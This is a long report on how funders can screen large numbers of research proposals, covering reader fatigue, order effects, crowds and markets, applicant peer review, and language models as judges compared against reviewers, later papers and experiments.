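Ranking proposals by expected quality gives by far the highest average quality, but it selects no more of the exceptional proposals than a random draw. Readers have so little information about the novel proposals that they can hardly ever be confident enough in one to rank it above the best conventional work. Reserving half the places for novel proposals and half for conventional ones lowers the average but keeps about four times as many exceptional proposals.

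Ranking by expected quality therefore suits a funder that wants a good average, while dividing the places suits one looking for a single breakthrough.

Dividing the places helps only if novel proposals vary more in quality than the others. If their standard deviation were also 1, there would be only a one-in-twenty chance that the 200 novel proposals included an exceptional one, and reserving places for them would be a waste. Berg's circus acts, with their flops and hits, fit the assumption of a wider spread, but research projects may not follow the same pattern.

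Better judgement would also help. If readers could judge novel proposals with r = 0.5, the ordinary ranking would keep about 25 of them and between four and five of the exceptional proposals, without any reserved places.

### Scoring novelty and feasibility separately

Dividing the places requires knowing which proposals are novel, and separate scores can show this. Deichmann and colleagues describe a procedure by Baer and Zhang in which people working alone first rate standardised descriptions of the ideas. After a first cut, the group discusses novelty and usefulness in separate conversations, and each member then ranks the remaining ideas independently.

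Rietzschel's first experiment suggests that naming both novelty and feasibility as criteria changes little. If readers add the two scores, a safe proposal can still make up for its lack of novelty with high marks for feasibility. A funder that wants novel ideas can instead set a modest minimum for feasibility, then rank the remaining proposals by novelty or by their likely impact if they work.

Readers may also judge originality better if they have to write about it. In Licuanan and colleagues' experiment, when the emails were simple, students who first wrote a short report on a campaign's originality misjudged the originality of highly original campaigns by 0.91 points, compared with 1.29 under other conditions. Writing about the team's general performance did not help. Students who did that had an average error of 1.70 when the emails were cluttered with irrelevant messages and they had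 no training in creativity.

Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving readers a computed measure of novelty, such as the share of new topic pairs. This could work for proposals that people write without knowing about the measure. AI-generated proposals could defeat it easily. The medical vocabulary in the experiment had 26,579 terms, which make about 353 million pairs, and a language model told to find unused ones could produce novel-looking nonsense all day. (Asking a model to judge novelty has problems of its own.)

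### Keeping proposals on which readers disagree

Some funders might prefer to look for disagreement among readers. If one reader loves a proposal and two dislike it, the first may have seen something the others missed, whereas three lukewarm scores suggest a dull proposal.

At the medical school, scores for the most novel fifth of proposals were no more spread out than scores for the rest, which is evidence against using disagreement to find novel proposals. Disagreement is also hard to measure with few readers. If opinions on one proposal are truly one and a half times as spread out as opinions on another, and three readers score each, the first proposal will show the wider spread only 69% of the time, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

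A simpler rule is to keep any proposal that at least one reader strongly supports. If three readers each nominate their top tenth and their scores are only slightly correlated, the funder keeps about 26% of the proposals. For a proposal at the top 1% cutoff, the table compares this rule with averaging the three scores and keeping the same share.

| Readers' accuracy on this proposal | Kept by averaging | Kept if any reader nominates it |
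|---|---|---|
| All three have r = 0.3 | 71% | 61% |
| One has r = 0.7, the others r = 0 | 61% | 75% |

Averaging cancels out some of the readers' errors, so it is better when they all understand the proposal equally well. If only one of them understands it, nomination is better because the other two can't drag down its score. This may be common with proposals that combine distant fields, but a reader can also be enthusiastic about a proposal they don't understand. A funder could use nomination only for proposals that combine distant fields, and record which readers' nominations later do well.

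### Changing who reads what

Nomination works best when the group is likely to include someone who understands the proposal. In the engineering firm, panels favoured more novel projects when their members had more varied expertise, and less novel ones when they had more to read at one meeting. A typical meeting covered 44 proposals of all kinds, so adding many AI-generated proposals could unintentionally make panels more conservative. Removing duplicates first, or holding more and shorter meetings, would reduce the load at each meeting.

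Criscuolo also recommends bringing in outside experts with no ties to the applicants, as the drug company GlaxoSmithKline has done. An officemate on the panel is no substitute for an outside expert, because sharing an office with a panel member helped applicants mainly when their projects were not very novel. This evidence shows only that panels gave the extra novel projects more money, not that those projects were good.

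Berg's results suggest using readers who still produce their own ideas, or asking managers to do some creative work. In the circus study, people who were both creators and managers predicted better than pure managers, but not as well as pure creators. Britain's plan to have applicants review one another's proposals would bring in such readers, but applicants would have a reason to mark down their rivals.

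Specialists are still useful for finding faults, as long as the funder allows for their stricter marking. If each proposal goes to a different specialist, a proposal may lose only because its reader was closer to the topic. Boudreau and colleagues suggest correcting each score for the reader's usual severity and distance from the topic. This makes scores from different readers comparable, but it doesn't remove a penalty for novelty that all the readers share.

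Different readers won't help a proposal whose real weakness is that the data don't exist yet. For such proposals, Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty they resolve. The researcher interested in the small language could first get enough money to build a dataset and find a news organisation willing to take part. A panel could then use this evidence to decide on the full project.

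## Organising human readers: fatigue, order, experts and crowds

A funder who has found good readers still has to decide how many proposals to give each one, in what order, and how to turn their opinions into a decision. In several studies, these choices affected the scores and funding that proposals received.

### How much each person reads

In 2006 IBM held an online brainstorm, the Innovation Jam, for its employees, their families and its clients. *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In?* (Schnier, Raasch and Schweisfurth) reports that IBM then gave 50 managers several weeks to evaluate 50,000 ideas. *IBM taps into its workers' bright ideas* (Monaghan) puts the number of ideas at 37,000 and says that about 50 people had 1,000 posts each to read. At two minutes a post, that would take each person 33 hours, not counting any time spent comparing posts.

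IBM had already used software to find the ideas that came up most often and were best received, so an idea that only one engineer had and few colleagues noticed was at a disadvantage before any manager read it. The readers produced a list of 31 ideas, and IBM eventually funded ten new businesses, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *An Inside View of IBM's 'Innovation Jam'*.

In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) studied 922 organisations that had asked outsiders for suggestions and received 105,127 of them. They measured each suggestion's content, structural and personal distance from what the organisation knew. Greater distance of each kind made the organisation less likely to pay attention to a suggestion, even though it had asked outsiders for unfamiliar ideas, and the effect grew as the pool became more crowded. The study did not measure the suggestions'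 value, so the neglected ones may have been no better than the others.

In *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game* (INSEAD Knowledge), Piezunka compares reviewing a large number of suggestions to returning from holiday to a full inbox, when many people answer the easy messages first. Some organisations also press staff to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions, and the quickest way to do that is to choose ones that need little change. Piezunka advises dropping such quotas and aiming for perhaps 100 ideas from very different people instead of 10,000 from anyone.

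A much larger pool of ideas should yield a better top-scoring idea, but in the simple screening model a modest loss of accuracy can cancel this benefit. If reading 10,000 ideas instead of 100 lowered a reader's accuracy from 0.3 to 0.2, the top-scoring idea would on average be hardly any better, despite a hundred times as much reading.

Long lists can harm judgement in several ways, and the remedies differ. Someone with 300 proposals to read in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each, and must skim from the start. More readers or fewer proposals will help, but a break will not. Someone with enough time for each proposal may still be tired by late afternoon, and a break might be enough to fix that. A fresh reader with plenty of time may also mark a proposal down because the previous one was excellent. Neither rest nor a lighter load prevents this, but giving each reader a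 different order keeps the same proposal from being marked down every time.

### The effect of the previous decision

Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2021), in *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, returned to the engineering firm whose panels had preferred middling novelty. They studied the panel with the most applications, in which five senior people discussed projects one at a time and decided on each before moving on. The panel's secretary sorted the projects by practice area, such as acoustics or bridges. Within each area, the order followed surname or application number, sometimes reversed, or was random. The order therefore had little to do with quality, so the researchers could study its effect on 588 decisions.

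A project that came straight after a funded one received a 23% smaller share of the money it asked for, and the reduction was 55% towards the end of a meeting. There was weaker evidence that order changed whether a project got any money.

The panel may have been making a mistake similar to the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who has just seen a coin land heads expects tails. A panel that has just funded a good project may expect the next one to be worse. The reduction was larger after two funded projects in a row, which fits this explanation, although the difference could be due to chance.

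Criscuolo and colleagues also tested other explanations. If the panel had been comparing each project with the one before, it should have been harsher after a strong project, but it was slightly more generous. A shortage of money did not explain the pattern either, since the firm usually struggled to spend its research budget, and a decision three places earlier had no clear effect. However, neighbouring projects often came from the same practice area, so the panel may sometimes have had a sensible reason not to fund two in a row. The researchers adjusted for how similar each project was to those already funded, but measures of similarity can miss a lot.

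Criscuolo and colleagues found that a panel's previous decision had more influence on the next one as the meeting went on. By their equation, this effect appears at around the tenth project. Being late in the meeting did not in itself reduce a project's funding. They attribute the effect to tiredness, which they inferred from the order of the projects and did not measure. A panel near the end of its agenda may also be short of time, and if hurry is the cause, a break would make things worse unless the meeting also had fewer projects.

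The problem occurred even with a panel of five. One director introduced each project and led the discussion, and the reduction was larger when that director had a lot of material to introduce or knew more about the subject than the others. The rest of the panel may have relied on the introducer's view, including any bias in it.

### The disadvantage of going first

Founders of new companies often compete for money by presenting to judges in turn. *In Pitch Contests, Going First Is a Disadvantage* (Shane, Clingingsmith and Conley, 2020) found that judges in four such contests consistently rated the first two contestants lower than later ones. Nerves might explain part of this, because those who go first haven't yet watched anyone else present.

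A Beijing innovation fund made it possible to rule that out. Its evaluators read written proposals alone at a computer, in a hotel where the organisers forbade them to communicate. *Good to Go First?* (Bian, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses the fund's records to compare the scores a proposal got from evaluators who read it first with those from evaluators who read it later. A company whose proposal was read first needed total assets in the top tenth to score as well as a company with assets in the bottom tenth whose proposal was read later.

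In data on 400 evaluators and 2,938 proposals, the first proposal each evaluator read scored over 8% lower than the rest, according to HKU Business School's *After you. No, really*. Tiredness can't explain a penalty on the first proposal. The researchers think that evaluators avoid extreme marks until they know what a typical proposal looks like, and that newcomers start with too high a standard. Evaluators who had worked in venture capital, and were used to stronger companies, were especially hard on the first proposal.

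Five evaluators scored each proposal, each reading in their own order, so one low score reduced a proposal's average by only about a fifth of the full penalty, or less than 2%. If all five had read the proposals in the same order, the company read first would have lost the full 8%. With about 30 proposals per evaluator, separate random orders would put roughly one proposal in six first on somebody's list.

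The researchers suggest three ways to reduce the penalty itself. The fund could start each evaluator on a few old proposals whose scores don't count, let them look through several proposals before they begin marking, or have software correct the first scores afterwards. Entering all scores at the end would also help, but by then evaluators may have forgotten the early proposals. Shane and colleagues advise judges to reconsider their first ratings, which is simple with five pitches but much harder with thirty proposals.

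### What readers gain from reading

Evaluating other people's proposals might leave readers with less energy for their own research. Schnier, Raasch and Schweisfurth tested this with records from a manufacturer whose employees submit ideas online and evaluate their colleagues' ideas. They traced 185,681 ideas at one of its main plants between 2004 and 2018.

Employees were about three times as likely to submit an idea of their own on a day when they evaluated someone else's as on the day before. They were still about 30% to 40% more likely to do so over the next three days, and the effect lasted about two weeks. On an average day, only about one evaluator in 200 submitted an idea. Ideas from the week after an evaluation were 19% more valuable than the evaluators' other ideas, though no more novel.

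The effect was strongest when employees evaluated ideas on unfamiliar topics. They often proposed a new solution to the problem the other person had raised. A proposal with a good question and a poor method may therefore be useful to its reader even if the funder rejects it. Funders could easily add a box to the review form for ideas that the proposal prompted.

Employees chose when to do their evaluations, so a quiet afternoon could have led to both an evaluation and a new idea. The researchers ran several checks and concluded that evaluating did cause the increase. But the workloads were light, averaging three ideas per evaluator per year. The benefit was smaller on days when someone evaluated three or more ideas, and the study cannot show what would happen to someone reading 60 proposals.

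### Comparing experts and crowds by results

Experts and crowds often prefer different proposals, but their disagreement alone does not show who is right. Consumers predicted sales of Quirky's household products better than experts did, but they were judging what they themselves would buy.

Mollick and Nanda (2016) made a similar comparison by having a panel of experts evaluate theatre projects that had sought crowdfunding. The experts and the crowd agreed more than chance would predict. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down. These projects turned out about as well as those that both groups liked. Deniz and Sørensen (2019), in *Organizational vs. Crowd Selection*, cite the study as evidence that crowds are less likely to reject an early idea with strong potential.

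The crowd may have made fewer false rejections because it accepted more projects, rather than because it had better judgement. The comparison of results also leaves out projects that the experts liked and the crowd did not fund, many of which may never have been staged. And people who back a play are likely to buy tickets and tell their friends, so their support can help it succeed, whereas approving a chemistry proposal does not affect how the reaction turns out.

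The choice of judges can also affect what people propose. In two online contests, Deniz and Sørensen varied what participants knew about who would judge their ideas and how many judges there would be. People who expected a crowd to judge them proposed a wider variety of ideas. The researchers' explanation is that people can easily aim at one known manager's tastes but struggle to guess those of a large group. A funder that publishes detailed profiles of its panel may therefore get more proposals tailored to the panel and fewer surprising ones.

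### A market in ideas

A preference market combines many people's opinions by letting them trade ideas like shares, using play money. Novozymes, a Danish company that makes industrial enzymes, set one up in 2011 to find new products. *How preference markets assist new product idea screening* (Lauto and Valentin, 2016) reports that 109 research and development staff took part over 12 working days and submitted 222 ideas. Participants could buy shares in any idea but their own. A program carried out each order immediately, raising the idea's price when someone bought and lowering it when someone sold.

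The ten ideas with the highest final prices went straight to senior managers. A committee of seven research managers then searched the rest for 15 more that the crowd might have overlooked. Lauto and Valentin compared the crowd's judgements with the committee's on 201 ideas below the top ten, including 14 of the committee's choices.

Twelve of those 14 came from the ideas the market ranked between 11th and 50th. If the committee had chosen at random, fewer than three would have come from that group. The committee and the market therefore agreed a good deal, unless the committee knew the prices and was influenced by them.

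The committee and the crowd seem to have chosen on different grounds. The committee favoured inventors with patents and long service, but was less likely to choose ideas from people who had published scientific papers. The crowd largely ignored inventors' records, except for contributions to the company's internal ideas site, which the committee also favoured. It gave higher prices to longer descriptions, but only up to a point. Adding a web link to a description of about 240 words was associated with a price about 1,000 lower, compared with a typical final price of 1,770. Attachments helped ideas with very short descriptions but hurt those with very long ones.

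Lauto and Valentin conclude that the crowd could not cope with so much information. The long entries with many links may instead have described weaker ideas. But if the crowd did mark them down for their length, this would be a serious drawback for research proposals, where the evidence that a method can work is often in an attachment. Asking for one page in a fixed format, with supporting material that readers open only if they need it, would at least present every proposal in the same way.

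A prediction market pays traders according to what happens in the world, but Novozymes's preference market gave prizes to the people whose shares were worth the most when trading closed. This rewarded traders for buying ideas they expected colleagues to buy, even ideas they thought were poor. Everyone could also see the prices, so the trades were not independent opinions, and an idea that did well on the first day could attract more buyers for that reason alone.

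Nobody compared the crowd's or the committee's choices with later sales. Few of the ideas would become products, and revenue would take years to appear. The design has one clear advantage for a funder worried about false rejections, since an idea could get through by convincing either the crowd or the committee.

### Asking a crowd for the worst ideas

Crowds may be more useful if they look for bad ideas. Klein and Garcia (2015) gave each member of a crowd a limited number of "lemons" to place on the ideas that seemed least promising. This filtered the ideas more accurately than asking people to rate each one on a scale, and took much less time. The result fits the evidence that computer filters and conference reviewers were also better at identifying weak work than the best work.

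Banken, Seeber and Maier (2019), in *Comparing Pineapples with Lilikois*, tested whether people are better at eliminating bad ideas when similar ideas are shown together. They showed 66 paid online workers 30 ideas each, in six sets of five, drawn from 100 entries to a contest for virtual-reality apps. The workers could remove as many ideas from each set as they liked. Workers who saw sets of similar ideas found the task easier than those who saw random sets, and their choices more often matched the human ratings used as the standard.

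All the similar sets consisted of entertainment apps, because no other category had enough entries. Entertainment apps may be easier for the public to judge, so the experiment doesn't prove that similarity was the cause. Still, sorting proposals by topic before dividing them among readers takes little work, especially if software has already grouped them to remove duplicates.

The workers spent about 15 seconds on each idea. Many probably read only the opening, since the screen showed just the first 100 characters unless they clicked for more. Banken and colleagues had also turned away 19 other workers, most of them for failing an attention check. Such quick screening may be good enough to remove an app idea that makes no sense, but it could miss a research proposal that opens dully and has its best idea on the second page.

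### When a crowd's errors cancel

Even when readers make independent mistakes, adding more readers helps only if each one knows something about the answer. Suppose each reader correctly judges whether a method would work 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote will be right 65% of the time with three readers and 85% with 25.

Some proposals mislead most readers in the same way. If a method sounds sensible but has a flaw that few readers notice, each reader may be right only 40% of the time. A majority vote of three readers is then right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 only 15%. The larger group is wrong more often, even though its verdict is more convincing.

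An average score can also hide what a few people know. Suppose 50 readers score a proposal for a new water filter. Five are chemists who know that the material dissolves in salt water, and they give the proposal 1 out of 10. The other 45 give it 7. The average is 6.4, which might well be enough to pass. If the funder had asked readers for the most serious fault, it could have sent the chemists' objection to another specialist and settled the matter in a few minutes.

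Crowds are therefore best suited to questions most people know something about, such as whether a product is appealing or a description makes sense. On technical questions, a funder needs readers who each understand at least part of the proposal, and a way for one informed reader to prevail on a point of fact when the others disagree. An objection should count for more than a low score only if someone can check it. Otherwise any specialist who dislikes a new method could block it by calling it impossible.

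### Applicants as readers

Distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals, can supply many informed readers at once. The number of available reviewers grows with the number of applications, whereas a fixed panel stays the same size.

Observatories were early to have applicants review each other's proposals, because astronomers ask for far more telescope time than there is. In a European Southern Observatory trial that Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues reported in 2020, volunteers among the applicants each reviewed eight proposals, and the results were statistically similar to those of a traditional panel. ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, adopted the method for most of its proposals in 2021 and gives each reviewer ten to rank. The European trial measured agreement, not whether the chosen observations led to discoveries, so applicants may be no better than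 panels at predicting which ones will. But if they are about as good, a funder can use them to save its panel a lot of reading.

Applicants who review each other's proposals have a reason to mark down their rivals, but in a large competition they have little to gain. Suppose 200 people compete for 20 places, and one of them pushes out a likely winner. The free place goes to one of the 180 people who would otherwise have lost, so that reviewer's chance of getting it is about 1 in 180. With 12 people competing for four places, it would be about 1 in 8. A small competition can remove the incentive by splitting applicants into two groups, each with its own places, and having each group review the other.

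In 2013, the US National Science Foundation tried giving applicants a small bonus in their own ranking if their reviews were close to those of the other reviewers. This discourages sabotage, but it also discourages reviewers from supporting an unusual proposal that the others are likely to dislike. A funder looking for exceptional ideas should probably avoid this bonus.

If authors must review eight other proposals for each one they submit, anyone submitting hundreds takes on thousands of reviews. This would deter mass submission only if people wrote the reviews themselves, and someone who has an AI system write the proposals may have it write the reviews too. The funder would then be using language models as reviewers without having chosen to.

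### Settings to start from

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 proposals, 50 readers, and time for 3,000 readings, or 60 per reader. No study has tested this whole arrangement, but the evidence suggests some reasonable starting points.

Ten proposals is a sensible first guess for one sitting. In the engineering firm, the previous decision began to affect the next at about the tenth project, though those decisions were made by a panel in discussion, and readers working alone may differ. At ten minutes a proposal, a sitting would last an hour and forty minutes, and each reader would need six sittings. Readers who regularly run out of time need fewer proposals, however many breaks they have.

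Each reader should get the proposals in a separate random order. Grouping them by topic can still help with comparisons, as long as the order within each topic is random and differs between readers. Starting with two old proposals, whose scores don't count, would let readers settle on a standard before they score the new ones. If everyone starts with the same two, the scores for those two also give a rough idea of who marks severely.

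Randomising the reading order also lets the laboratory check the length of its warm-up and sittings. If the proposals read first score lower on average than the rest, the warm-up is too short. If scores depend more on the previous score late in a sitting than early on, the sittings are too long. The laboratory could also give half of its readers a break after five proposals and compare the two groups, to help separate the effects of tiredness and hurry.

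Readers should write down their scores and reasons before they discuss anything. Criscuolo and colleagues recommend this, citing research showing that groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. Discussion is most useful when the scores differ widely or when someone has reported a specific fault. Keeping the scores from both before and after the meeting lets the laboratory check later which set predicted results better.

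A laboratory could use 3,000 readings to have three people read every proposal. If each reader has an accuracy of 0.3, their errors are independent, and the laboratory keeps the top 100 by average score, a proposal just inside the top 1% has about a 42% chance of being kept. With the same number of readings, one person could read each proposal, and four more could read each of the 500 left after the laboratory drops the lower half. This raises the chance to about 50%, because the extra readings go to proposals that could still make the top 100.

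The second plan lets a single reader reject a proposal, which is risky for unusual work. The laboratory could send any proposal that its first reader found unfamiliar straight to the second round, whatever its score. If 50 proposals advance this way, they will need 200 more readings, or four for each member of the group.

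## Language models as judges of research ideas

When language models scored grant applications, they agreed with reviewers a little less than the reviewers agreed with one another. Agreement with reviewers is weak evidence of which ideas would work, so other researchers have compared models' judgments with later papers and experiments. The results depend partly on how the model is prompted.

### Scoring one proposal at a time

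The simplest procedure is to give the model one proposal and a rubric, which lists the criteria and explains what each mark means. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) asked for marks from 1 to 5 on novelty, feasibility, clarity, breadth of application and soundness, with a comment on each, and then an overall mark. For feasibility, 1 meant unworkable under realistic constraints and 5 meant highly feasible with existing resources.

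Giving each proposal a mark takes only one reading per proposal, but the marks tend to bunch together. Although the prompt warned against inflated scores, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave 86% of the proposals an overall mark of at least 4, while the human reviewers' average reached 4 for only 24%. A funder can't use marks to pick the top tenth if most proposals have the same one.

Yes-or-no verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,099 research plans, without results, from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Reviewers had rated 641 of the papers high for soundness and 458 low. Twelve models judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a strict prompt that told them to call a plan unsound unless it was clearly strong.

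| Judge and prompt | Unsound plans rejected | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary | 26% | 8% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 80% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 28% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 100% |

A judge that rejected plans at random would reject the same share of both kinds, so the gap between the columns reflects skill at telling them apart. On average the gap was 18 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one. The strict prompt made the models reject more plans but didn't improve their ability to distinguish the two kinds.

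Ho and colleagues conclude that such models can't be trusted to screen proposals alone. But their leniency could help a funder who is worried about rejecting good proposals. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected more than a quarter of the unsound plans and only 3% of the sound ones. Real proposals would be harder to sort, because Ho and colleagues left out papers with middling soundness scores. The reviewers had also seen each paper's results, while the models had not. When 12 researchers judged 327 of the plans without seeing the results, the models still passed 65% of those the researchers considered unsound. All 12 models tested are at least a generation behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

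### Comparing two proposals

A model can instead compare two proposals and pick the better one, which avoids the need for a pass mark. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare four systems that write research proposals. The judges were two fairly recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. On each of 100 topics, each judge compared every pair of proposals and chose a winner or a tie on each of five criteria. It judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, because models often favour a proposal for its position. With six pairs per topic, each judge made 1,200 comparisons.

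If the judge chooses proposal A in both orders, A wins. If it chooses whichever proposal came first, the screener can't tell from its answers which one is better and should record a tie.

Allowing ties also makes disagreements easier to interpret. Two researchers ranked the proposals on ten of the topics, and their preferences matched exactly in 44% of comparisons. In another 46%, one chose a winner and the other called a tie. A researcher and a model chose opposite winners only 7% to 10% of the time.

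### Turning comparisons into a ranking

The Bradley–Terry model gives each proposal a strength and assumes that a proposal of strength a beats one of strength b with probability:

a / (a + b)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the results. Suppose judges make 15 comparisons of each pair among three proposals, A, B and C. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because 4/(4+2) = 10/15, 2/(2+1) = 10/15, and 4/(4+1) = 12/15.

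Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same idea on another scale, where doubling a proposal's strength adds 120 points. After each comparison, a program updates both ratings:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the chance of winning implied by the old ratings. K sets how far one result can move a rating. If two proposals both start at 1,500 and K is 32, the winner moves to 1,516 and the loser to 1,484.

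Elo ratings depend slightly on the order of the matches. If A beats B, B beats C and then C beats A, each proposal has one win and one loss, but C ends about two points above A. Bradley–Terry rates all three equally, so it is the better choice when all the results are already in.

Comparing every pair of n proposals in both orders takes n(n − 1) judgements, or 9,900 for 100 proposals and 999,000 for 1,000. A ranking doesn't need every pair. If each proposal is compared with m others of similar strength, the standard error of its rating is about 347/√m Elo points. Suppose proposal A would beat proposal B 75% of the time, a difference of 191 points. For that difference to be twice its standard error, each proposal needs about 27 opponents. If A would win only 60% of the time, each needs about 200. With 27 opponents each, 1,000 proposals take 27,000 judgements, counting both orders.

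A knockout tournament among 1,000 proposals needs only 999 comparisons, but it often eliminates the best proposal. A proposal with a 90% chance of winning each match would win all ten rounds only 35% of the time. A more sensible way to save effort is to score every proposal once and compare only those near the cut-off.

More comparisons measure a judge's preferences more precisely, but they don't make those preferences track quality more closely. If the preferences correlate with quality at 0.3, even a tournament that recovers them exactly will produce a ranking that correlates with quality at 0.3.

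### Checking the judge against people

A study by Chen, Pradhan and colleagues shows why similar marks don't guarantee a similar ranking. In the study, 35 student teams, working either with an AI or on their own, wrote and revised one-page proposals on 20 questions in machine learning and language processing, producing 70 versions. Human reviewers and four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then marked them. Only the Claude model dates from 2026, and all four are well behind current models.

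GPT-4.1's marks were closer to the reviewers' average than a single human reviewer's were (0.48 points away, compared with 0.57), but they correlated less with that average (0.42, compared with 0.58). A judge can get close to the average by giving every proposal a middling mark, but those marks would be useless for choosing between proposals. Although Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked proposals 0.83 points too low on average, its correlation of 0.46 was the highest among the models. Marking too low doesn't matter if the funder uses only the order of the proposals.

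When ranking proposals on the same question, GPT-4.1 put pairs in the same order as the human panel 80.5% of the time, compared with 83.1% for a single reviewer and 59.8% for Qwen. GPT-4.1 picked the panel's favourite on 55% of questions, compared with 70% for single reviewers and about 30% expected from guessing, since each question had three or four proposals. The single-reviewer figures are probably too high, because each reviewer's own marks appear to count towards the panel's average.

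The models' judgments were closest to the reviewers' on clarity and further off on novelty and feasibility. Funders need the least help judging clarity, because they can do it by skimming.

### Checking the judge against later papers

Another test is whether an idea the judge liked turned up in later research. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to write 200 ideas on ten AI topics, with access to literature only up to June 2023. The system generated half of the ideas by starting from a real paper and searching for related ones, and the other half from the topic name alone.

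Jiang converted the ideas and 27,589 later papers into embeddings, and counted an idea and a paper as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.96. Each paper had a score:

0.6 · citations + 0.4 · venue

The citation score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most cited paper in the pool. The venue score is 1 for seven leading conferences and 0 for everything else. Each idea received the score of its best matching paper, or 0 if it matched none.

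When scored against later papers, the ideas based on literature searches averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119, and 81% of the first set matched a paper, compared with 42% of the second. The judge, a mid-sized open model called Qwen3-32B, rated the two sets almost equally, with average overall marks of 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on searches, its novelty marks correlated negatively with the scores from later papers (−0.29), while its feasibility marks correlated positively (0.25). Neither correlation was clear in the other set. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

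The weakness of this measure is that an idea that would work brilliantly scores zero, the same as nonsense, if nobody tries it before the end of 2025. A slight variation on a popular method scores well if another group publishes it and many people cite it. Since a novel idea is by definition unlike most current work, even a perfect judge's novelty ratings might correlate negatively with these scores. Jiang acknowledges that the method may undervalue revolutionary ideas and that a zero doesn't prove an idea is bad.

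Matches can also be misleading. Llama's training data ran until December 2023, so the model may have seen some of the "future" papers. Vague ideas may match more papers than specific ones. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports a similar test in which one model matched more later papers but also made broader forecasts.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used human reviewers to test whether proposals that match no later paper are bad or just untried. Six models wrote proposals based on literature up to the end of 2025, and the researchers compared these proposals with papers from 2026. Eleven reviewers then read 96 of the proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other. The table gives the average marks out of 100.

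| | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 69 | 50 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 54 | 39 |
| Papers with no match | 72 | 49 |
| Proposals with no match | 47 | 38 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers expected less success from them than from matched proposals, but the overall ratings were almost the same. A zero on Jiang's scale therefore seems at most a mild warning. Some unmatched proposals also did well. One reviewer gave an overall score of 75 to a proposal for adding a topic model to a system that predicts how an environment will change, and thought it was a published paper.

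The reviewers may also have marked the AI proposals down unfairly, because in 86% of their reviews of those proposals they guessed that an AI had written the text. Nobody carried out the proposals to check whether the marks were accurate.

Another result from the study casts doubt on matching as a measure of quality. The proposals from Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most ideas in the 2026 papers but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5, compared with 36 to 47 for the other models. None of the six was among the strongest models available.

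### Checking the judge against experiments

Experiments avoid these problems, at least where a score is a good measure of success. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods, each compared in a published paper. They removed the results and asked models which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks (standard tests).

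Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time. After fine-tuning (further training) on 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer ones. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an inconsistent answer as wrong, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. They describe the models without fine-tuning as no better than chance, but compared with that 25%, those models may have had some ability to judge the pairs.

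Human experts found the task hard. On 45 pairs about language processing, the majority vote of five experts was right 49% of the time, compared with 64% for the trained system, a difference of only seven pairs. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

The most relevant test for new proposals used ideas that researchers had carried out but not published, about half of them written by an AI. The system predicted whether each idea beat a standard method and was right on 21 of 33. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

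A much smaller model can learn the same skill. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5 without this training. The researchers left out pairs with very similar results, so choosing between closely matched ideas would be harder. A laboratory in another field would need its own record of past experiments, including failures, to train such a judge.

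*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested the most current models. Three models proposed changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds, and then made the changes. Before seeing the results, five models predicted the new score for each of 269 ideas. The table's last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows the average change in score for each point of change a model predicted.

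| Judge | Correlation with results | Correct direction | Actual change per point predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.64 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.62 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.42 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.36 | 69% | 0.62 |

On average, the models predicted larger changes than the experiments produced. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one point, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8. A laboratory should therefore reduce these forecasts before deciding whether an experiment is worth its cost. Bansal and colleagues say that all the models underestimate large changes. This is true of the changes that turned out large, but any forecaster with incomplete information should make cautious predictions, and will therefore underestimate those changes.

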